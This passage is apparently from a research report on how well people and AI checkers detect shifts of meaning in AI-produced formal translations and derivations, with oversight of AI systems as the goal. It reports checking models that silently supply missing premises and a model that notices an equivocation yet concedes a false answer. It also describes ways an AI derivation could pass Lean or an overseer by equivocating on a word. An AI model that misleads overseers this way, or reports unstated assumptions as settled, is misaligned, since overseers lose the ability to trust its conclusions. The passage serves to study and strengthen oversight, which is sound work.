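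It is safer to leave no blank for the answer in the statement to be proved. Adamczewski and Bloom had to do this for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem in FrontierMath Erdős, their test of AI systems on open problems. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three statements, one for each number, and asked AI systems to prove or disprove each.

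### How often translations change the meaning

People can't write every trusted statement themselves if AI systems are to formalize whole textbooks, so researchers are developing autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original.

In a pilot study of 400 translations by an autoformalizer they describe as state-of-the-art, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Four kinds of change accounted for 94% of the cases they found, including swapping the order of "for every" and "there is" and dropping a condition. Many such mistranslations are still provable, so proving them doesn't expose the mistake.

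A larger study found much lower success rates with smaller or openly available models. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. They counted a translation as correct if Lean could process it and an automatic judge found it faithful:

| Material | Correct translations by the best model |
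|---|---|
| Theorems, exercises and examples | 9.8% |
| Definitions | 16.7% |
| About 700 items that depend on the longest chains of other definitions | 2.6% |

Most translations failed because Lean couldn't process them, which is easy to notice. It is more worrying that, for the model that did best on theorems, the judge found only 48.4% of the translations Lean could process to be faithful. Another model got Lean to process more of its translations, but only 8.4% of those were faithful. The models are far behind the best current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of what AI can now do. They still show that getting Lean to process a translation is a poor substitute for checking its meaning. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with human labels on only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions in a separate test.

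### Automatic judges

Better judges would reduce the work for people. In Patel and colleagues' test of 200 translations, the best judge, GPT-5.2 with carefully written instructions, correctly assessed 86% of the definitions and 80% of the statements.

Mohammad and Sheikh's method generates statements that the original theorem should imply, and others that should imply it. It then uses Lean, rather than only a model's opinion, to test whether the translation has the same logical relations to them. For example, the extreme value theorem implies that a particular continuous function has a maximum on the interval from 0 to 1, but the version with the swapped quantifiers doesn't. The benchmark had 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. With false alarms on 3% of faithful translations, the method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones, while a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%.

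That result probably overstates how well the method works, because fixed rules had introduced the errors and the method checks for the same kinds. On 384 real translations, its agreement with experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The language model's agreement with experts was 0.58, and two experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples, the method classified a translation as faithful even though it turned a true theorem into a false statement. The theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. A homomorphism is a map that respects an operation such as addition, its kernel here is the set of elements it sends to the identity, and an injective map never sends two different elements to the same element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements needn't have inverses.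 Mohammad and Sheikh treat this change as a difference of convention, because they think the statement doesn't use the extra properties of groups. But the statement is false for monoids. One counterexample maps the natural numbers under addition to the set containing 0 and 1, where combining two elements means taking the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 goes to 0, so the kernel is trivial, yet 1 and 2 both go to 1. A separate test, which compares the types of object in the two statements, did flag the change.

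*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, and comes from a different group from the one that studied the Erdős problems. It begins with a textbook theorem about a vector space. Earlier in the textbook, the scalars are allowed to be real or complex numbers, but a published translation of the theorem covered only complex numbers. That translation was part of ProofNet, a benchmark built by experts, until other experts corrected it. The theorem doesn't specify which numbers it covers, so nobody could have found the mistake from the theorem alone.

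The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 translations into Lean, with the context needed to judge them. Four experts spent about eight person-months connecting phrases in the original to the matching parts of the Lean code and marking each of the 4,982 connections as faithful or not. Eight models then did the same task. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects. Its markings implied a verdict on each translation, and these verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It scored 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of defects a model finds with the share of its reports that are right.

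A good model may be much more useful for deciding whether to reject a translation than for repairing one. Someone who fixes the defect the model reported should expect another and have the new version checked from the beginning.

Feng, Mao and colleagues also removed the context from some items. For 85 of them, the translation was then faithful on one reasonable reading of the original and unfaithful on another, so the right verdict was "undecidable". They compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with those it gave when the context settled the reading:

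| What the model saw | "Faithful" | "Unfaithful" | "Undecidable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context that made the translation faithful | 96.9% | 3.1% | Not an option |
| Context that made it unfaithful | 0% | 100% | Not an option |
| No context | 25.5% | 46.3% | 28.2% |

The model interpreted both readings almost perfectly when they were spelled out. Without the context, it usually supplied its own assumption and gave a definite verdict. The test was about judging translations, but a meaning can shift in an AI system's derivation in much the same way. Asking a model whether a translation is faithful may therefore work less well than first asking what different things the original could mean.

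### Using Lean to check ordinary proofs

Lean can also help to check a proof written in prose, if someone translates its steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FaithSieve* that the formal version of a step may mean something different from the original, and that a good prover may get past a mistake by proving the result another way. If a proof goes from A to B and then from B to C, a formal proof that A implies C doesn't show that either step was right.

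Their system breaks a proof into small steps and counts a result from Lean only if the formal statement matches the step closely enough. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on finding the first error in a proof, or recognising that there was none:

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | With FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| 350 from olympiad-style mathematics | 72.29% | 81.43% |
| 200 from university mathematics | 75.0% | 84.5% |

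This is a worthwhile improvement, but the system still depends on a model to decide whether the meanings match.

Mistakes by such judges can do harm when an AI system keeps revising a translation. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) prove in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* that, in the procedure they study, revision can spoil a correct translation only if a check first wrongly rejects it. The system then revises the correct translation, and the new version may change the meaning without any judge noticing. Even if a judge notices, the procedure may keep the new version because it has fewer errors in the proof assistant. In their experiments, a rule that put the proof assistant's verdict first accepted changes in meaning that the judges had flagged. When the judges and the proof assistant conflict, it makes more sense to go back to the version with the right meaning and look for another way to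 pass the proof assistant's checks.

### Review by experts

Experts still read important statements themselves. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 formal conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of them from Formal Conjectures, an open collection maintained by Google DeepMind. An AI system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation against the original problem. Comparator then checked the proofs that AI systems submitted. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures within the test's budget, and five in total counting further attempts.

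This was an efficient use of an expert's time because Bloom had to approve each statement only once, however many proofs arrived and however long they were. Few people know these problems better, and he knew their history well enough to choose between versions of a problem. In problem 741, the choice between meanings of "density" had changed the answer.

However, a proof may establish more than its statement records, and someone who reads only the statement will miss it. Problem 74 concerns graphs in which every part with n vertices becomes two-colourable after we delete at most f(n) edges. GPT-6 Astra proved that for some slowly growing function f, three colours are always enough for the whole graph. The formal statement doesn't identify the function, but the argument in the proof appears to work when f(n) grows like log n / log log n.

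Expert review can also miss mistakes, as the one in ProofNet shows. Two experts who review a statement separately might catch more, especially if each first writes down what the statement should imply in a few simple cases. Testing the statement on extreme cases such as the empty set would also help. This would expose a version of the extreme value theorem that doesn't require a non-empty set, since an empty set contains no point where the function could reach its maximum.

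### Premises without agreed definitions

Even in mathematics, this kind of review depends on having definitions to review. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which states that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal. At the time, Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Before anyone could state the conjecture in Lean, somebody had to write the missing definitions and others had to check them. AI systems also have more trouble where definitions are missing. Patel and colleagues found that models translated a definition correctly significantly more often if Mathlib already contained it.

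But mathematicians agree on what those two quantities are, so a reviewer can check a new definition against the textbooks. Most of the words in an overseer's premises have no such standard. Since most of the evidence comes from mathematics, we can only infer that these methods apply to those words, and some parts of the methods carry over better than others.

The data protection officer could copy the arrangement behind Comparator. The officer would write down the premises and the conclusion, with one symbol for "removed from the index" and another for "unrecoverable", and the AI system would have to prove exactly that conclusion. Lean would reject the argument about deleted records until somebody supplied the missing premise that links the two symbols. The officer would need to read the premises, the conclusion and what the symbols stand for, but not the proof.

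The protection depends on who chooses the symbols. If the AI system translates the officer's sentences and uses one symbol for both senses of "deleted", Lean will accept the argument, and Comparator will confirm that nobody has tampered with it. A formal definition might not help much. The officer could define "unrecoverable" as "such that nobody can restore the data with reasonable effort", but "reasonable effort" would then be an undefined symbol, and Lean would let it mean anything that makes the premises true.

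Pollack thought the gap between formal and informal mathematics might close in the distant future, once people state every new conjecture in terms that are already formal. That could happen because mathematicians can decide to use a term only in its formal sense from now on. A company could do the same for "deleted" in its own policies. But it couldn't do so for sentences the officer had already accepted in the ordinary sense of the word. The officer would have to reread those using the new definition.

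## How well people and models notice a changed meaning

Rereading a premise helps only if the officer notices that a word in it has changed meaning. People often miss even a plainly wrong word if it fits the context. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's.

### The Moses illusion

Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, but people still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the relevant facts. People missed the wrong name only when it was related to the right one, so many missed "Moses" but nobody missed "Nixon".

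Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people to test two possible explanations: that people notice the mistake and politely ignore it, or that they don't care enough to look. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and could always choose an answer such as "This question can't be answered in this form". People still gave the "Moses" answer to between 39% and 53% of the faulty questions. In one experiment, the researchers checked afterwards whether people knew the right names. Even when they did, they missed the wrong name 52% of the time.

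Paying people for accuracy made little difference. In the last two experiments, some people gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They gave the "Moses" answer to an average of 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.9 for people who received only a flat fee. Most of this improvement came from choosing "don't know" more often, not from spotting more of the wrong names.

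Speckmann and Unkelbach favour partial matching as the explanation, in which a reader compares a question with what they remember and accepts it once enough of it matches. Moses and Noah are both old men in the Bible whose stories involve water, so "Moses" matches well enough. If people read derivations the same way, closely related meanings should be the hardest to tell apart, and promising the officer a bonus for careful reading may not help much.

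"Deleted" might be even harder to catch than "Moses". Moses is the wrong name, so a reader will find the mistake by comparing every word with the story. "Deleted" is an ordinary word for what each premise describes, so a reader has to compare the premises with each other to find the mistake.

One of Erickson and Mattson's changes did reduce errors, to 26.5%. They replaced the question with a statement that began with the wrong name, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true. This changed both the word order and the task, so we can't tell which mattered more. But an overseer could try something similar by taking the important word from the derivation and judging whether a statement about it is true, such as "'Deleted' in the log means that nobody can recover the record."

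These experiments tested single questions rather than arguments. An overseer's situation is closer to the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, in which judges could remain confused about "the iceberg" even after an opponent tried to explain its two meanings.

### Many versions of one concept

People who share a word may not share a concept, though we have so far assumed that the overseer's words have a meaning for the AI system to match. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person compared one animal or politician with 36 pairs of others and answered every question twice.

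When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, adding a group only if it explained the answers enough to justify the extra complexity. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. From these counts they estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of even common concepts exist in the wider population. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

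Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, and was as low as 33% for some concepts. This can't be the ordinary rate at which two people give the same answer. If a fraction p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²,

which is never below one half. The 50% figure must measure something else or contain a mistake, so the groups are better evidence.

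A second experiment supports these findings. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals.

These differences may matter less for derivations than they seem to. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still agree about which animals are penguins, and a derivation about penguins usually depends only on which animals are penguins. The results are more worrying for words like "graceful" or "safe", where people disagree about what they apply to.

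People also don't realise how much they differ. Marti and colleagues asked them to guess how many others out of 100 would give the same answer. Unless agreement was very high, people guessed about two thirds, even when almost nobody agreed with them. An overseer with an unusual concept of "unrecoverable" would therefore probably not think to mention it.

An AI system that has learned how most people use a word may still misread a particular overseer. An average of everyone's answers could describe a concept that nobody has. A colleague's answer isn't a safe substitute for the officer's, especially if the colleague does a different job. *Avoiding Conflict* notes that speakers with different expertise can know different things about words. To compare its reading with the officer's, the AI system needs the officer's own answers about cases such as the backup tape.

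### A concept that widens

Even one person's concept can change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students each looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the end, those students called dots blue that they would have called purple at the beginning. Students who saw a steady proportion of blue dots didn't change how they judged the colours.

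People became more willing to call a dot blue as blue dots became rarer, even when they were told about the change in advance, asked to be consistent, or paid for being consistent. They became less willing when the researchers made blue dots more common instead.

The effect also appeared with concepts closer to an overseer's work. In one experiment, people judged 240 proposals for scientific studies as if they sat on an ethics committee. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier.

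Suppose the officer accepts the sentence "We report every serious incident to the regulator" in a year with many data thefts, and has thefts in mind. By the next year thefts have become rare, and the officer counts an email sent to the wrong customer as a serious incident. The AI system combines the old sentence with the new judgment and concludes that the company reported the email. The officer has accepted both premises and the AI system has added none, but the conclusion may be false because the officer's meaning has changed. Any record of what the officer meant therefore needs a date as well as the officer's name.

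Concepts don't always widen in this way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the result with many studies, mostly of visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, telling people after each answer whether they were right can affect which way their judgment shifts. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite studies in which judgments of women's body size shifted but judgments of men's didn't. An overseer who rarely sees a faulty derivation might start to find fault with good ones or miss more of the bad ones.

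Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. In a test where that category was rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members and almost never put other numbers in it. The network's version of the rare category had therefore shrunk, whereas people's had grown. This is weak evidence about large language models, which learn very differently, but it shows that a person and a program could start with the same concept, see the same examples, and end up with different concepts.

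### Models that notice and give in

An overseer might ask a second AI system to look for changes of meaning. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called LoFa to test how well models resist bad arguments. LoFa contains 19,492 arguments for false answers to factual questions, each using one of ten fallacies, including equivocation.

The test begins by checking that the model knows the right answer and doesn't abandon it when someone merely asserts a false one. The model then hears up to three fallacious arguments and answers the question again after each. It resists if it never switches to the false answer, so "don't know" counts as resisting. These are the rates after three arguments, averaged over four sets of questions:

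| Model | Resisted equivocation | Average for all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 89% |

Equivocation was the most effective fallacy against all three Llama models. Larger Llama models resisted most other fallacies much better than smaller ones, but size made little difference to how well they resisted equivocation. All six models are far less capable than today's best, which may do much better.

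LoFa's examples of equivocation aren't very subtle, and some openly redefine a word. In one, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answers that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. Its opponent argues that Brazil was the real host because it provided the tournament's spirit, then because it provided many of the players, and finally because a Brazilian network broadcast the matches. The model first replies that a host is normally the country that organises the event. After the third argument, it concedes that Brazil is hosting "in a sense", and then changes its answer to Brazil.

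The model noticed the change of meaning but still gave in. An overseer should therefore examine whether a checking model's verdict follows from its own objections. The arguments could also include invented facts, which may have made them more persuasive. A fairer test of equivocation would compare each argument with one that used the same invented facts but kept the word's meaning fixed.

### Models that object to everything

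In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models could recognise fallacies in 502 joke posts from Reddit. In one post, a doctor has told a couple that they are going to have a "sun", and the writer asks how to harness its energy. When a post contained equivocation, the models included that label in their answers 51% to 89% of the time, with an average of 67%.

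The models almost never missed a fallacious post, but they often flagged sound sentences as fallacious. For example, one model flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. Models that reasoned at length before answering tended to make this error more often. If a checker flags most sound derivations, the officer learns very little from its objections.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, found the same problem with definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made an altered version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing words with related ones. They expected models to accept the correct definitions and to miss many of the alterations. Most models did nearly the opposite:

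| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16% | 96% |

Averaged across the two columns, the models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of them would look excellent judged by the last column alone.

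### Silent repairs

Opus 4.6 was more willing to accept definitions and accepted 37% of the altered ones. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of its explanations for these mistakes. In 62% of the sample, the model had noticed or engaged with the problem but accepted the definition anyway.

Sometimes a model supplied a definition's missing words from its own knowledge without saying so. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the altered version left out those four words. GPT-5.2 with reasoning called the altered definition correct and explained that the spare takes over when the primary element fails. Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of "demand paging" that no longer said where the computer moves the data.

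The models' responses might be defensible, since the shortened definitions aren't obviously false and helpful readers often fill small gaps. But filling gaps can also hide an equivocation, because an equivocal derivation is missing its bridge premise. Suppose a checking model reads that old records are deleted and therefore cannot leak. If it knows that well-run companies destroy their backups, it might supply that fact and approve the step. The officer would never learn that the conclusion depends on whether this company destroys its backups.

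Every model in the study was better at catching replaced words than missing phrases. Opus 4.6 rejected 83% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48% of those with a missing phrase. Of the 69 altered definitions that all the models accepted, 62 had a missing phrase. More recent models may still fill in missing information without saying so, since GPT-6 Astra usually gave a definite verdict on a mathematical translation even without the context needed to settle its meaning. Asking a checker to list its assumptions before it gives a verdict may help.

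### What these tests leave out

These tests all differ from an overseer's problem, which is to notice that a word has changed its meaning between two steps. The Moses questions have a wrong word in a single sentence, LoFa's arguments can redefine a word openly, and the Reddit posts are jokes that work only if readers see both meanings. Ejaz and colleagues tested definitions one at a time, so no model had to notice a change between steps.

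These tests also use a public standard for correct answers, such as the Bible, Wikipedia or a technical vocabulary. For an overseer, the standard is what they personally meant by a sentence they already believed. None of the tests above used premises that the readers had supplied. The tests also used words with familiar meanings, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an AI system uses different categories from ours and its meaning has no name in English.

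### An experiment on the real case

A better experiment would begin with the participants' own beliefs. The participants could be data protection officers, pharmacists or other people who make decisions in a field they know. It could go like this:

1. Each person writes down sentences about their work that they believe.
2. They say whether each sentence is true in a range of described situations. They also judge some other sentences, which will later serve as conclusions.
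3. An AI system writes derivations from these sentences. Half are sound. The other half are as similar as possible but contain a planted change of meaning.
4. A week later, the person reads the derivations in random order and decides whether each conclusion follows from what they believe. If it doesn't, they point to the word or step that went wrong.

The situations let the researchers confirm that a planted change is real for that person. A derivation counts as faulty only if the person's own answers include a countermodel. A dictionary couldn't settle this, because the person might use the word in an unusual way.

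People's answers aren't perfectly stable, so the researchers should ask about every situation twice. Suppose people repeat each answer 88% of the time, as in Marti and colleagues' first experiment, and a countermodel depends on three answers. If the answers vary independently, all three will stay the same 0.88³, or 68%, of the time. The main analysis should use only the countermodels whose answers all stay the same in the second round, and the researchers could report the rest separately as a measure of how much people's meanings drift.

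The planted changes should vary. Some could use two established meanings of a word, as with "deleted". To imitate a difference of ontology, the researchers could train a program to classify records from a few examples, find where its categories differ from the person's, and build derivations on the program's labels. Both the sound and the faulty derivations should include some conclusions the person would like to be true and some they would not, and some faulty derivations should have true conclusions. Otherwise people could do well just by rejecting conclusions they already doubted.

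Researchers would randomly assign people to work without help, with a warning that words may change meaning, or with one of several aids. One aid could be a table of situations to check. Another could show how separate copies of the AI system answered questions about a word, and a third could replace that word with a different one for each meaning. Everyone should have the same time, because otherwise an aid might help only by making people read more slowly.

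The results should count false alarms as well as successes. A standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty derivations they reject, F is the share of sound ones they reject, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who rejects 80% of the faulty derivations and 20% of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.68. Someone who rejects 95% and 75% catches more faults, but has a d′ of only 0.97.

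The experiment would need about 250 people in five groups, assuming that people catch half of the planted changes without help and 65% with an aid. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 independent judgments of faulty derivations in each group. But judgments by the same person aren't independent. If each person judges eight faulty derivations and the correlation between their judgments is 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, to about 410 judgments, or 51 people per group. A pilot study should first check how difficult the task is, since the logic students who tested counterexamples got nearly everything right even without counterexamples.

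Researchers could give the same derivations to current AI models, first with only the person's sentences and then with the person's answers about situations added. If a model improved a lot with the answers, it would have had the necessary skill but lacked information about what the person meant. Asking the model to define the word would be a poor substitute, because models can define a word correctly and still misapply it.

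Making half of the derivations faulty is efficient but unrealistic. If an AI system shifts a meaning in only one derivation out of twenty, overseers may behave differently, as people did when blue dots became rare. Some groups should see faults at that lower rate. Each person would then have to read 160 derivations to encounter eight faulty ones, so it would be more practical to recruit more people and give each of them fewer derivations. The researchers should wait until the end to tell participants which answers were right, because feedback along the way could change how they judge. They do need to tell them, because otherwise some participants will go back to work believing false conclusions about their own field.
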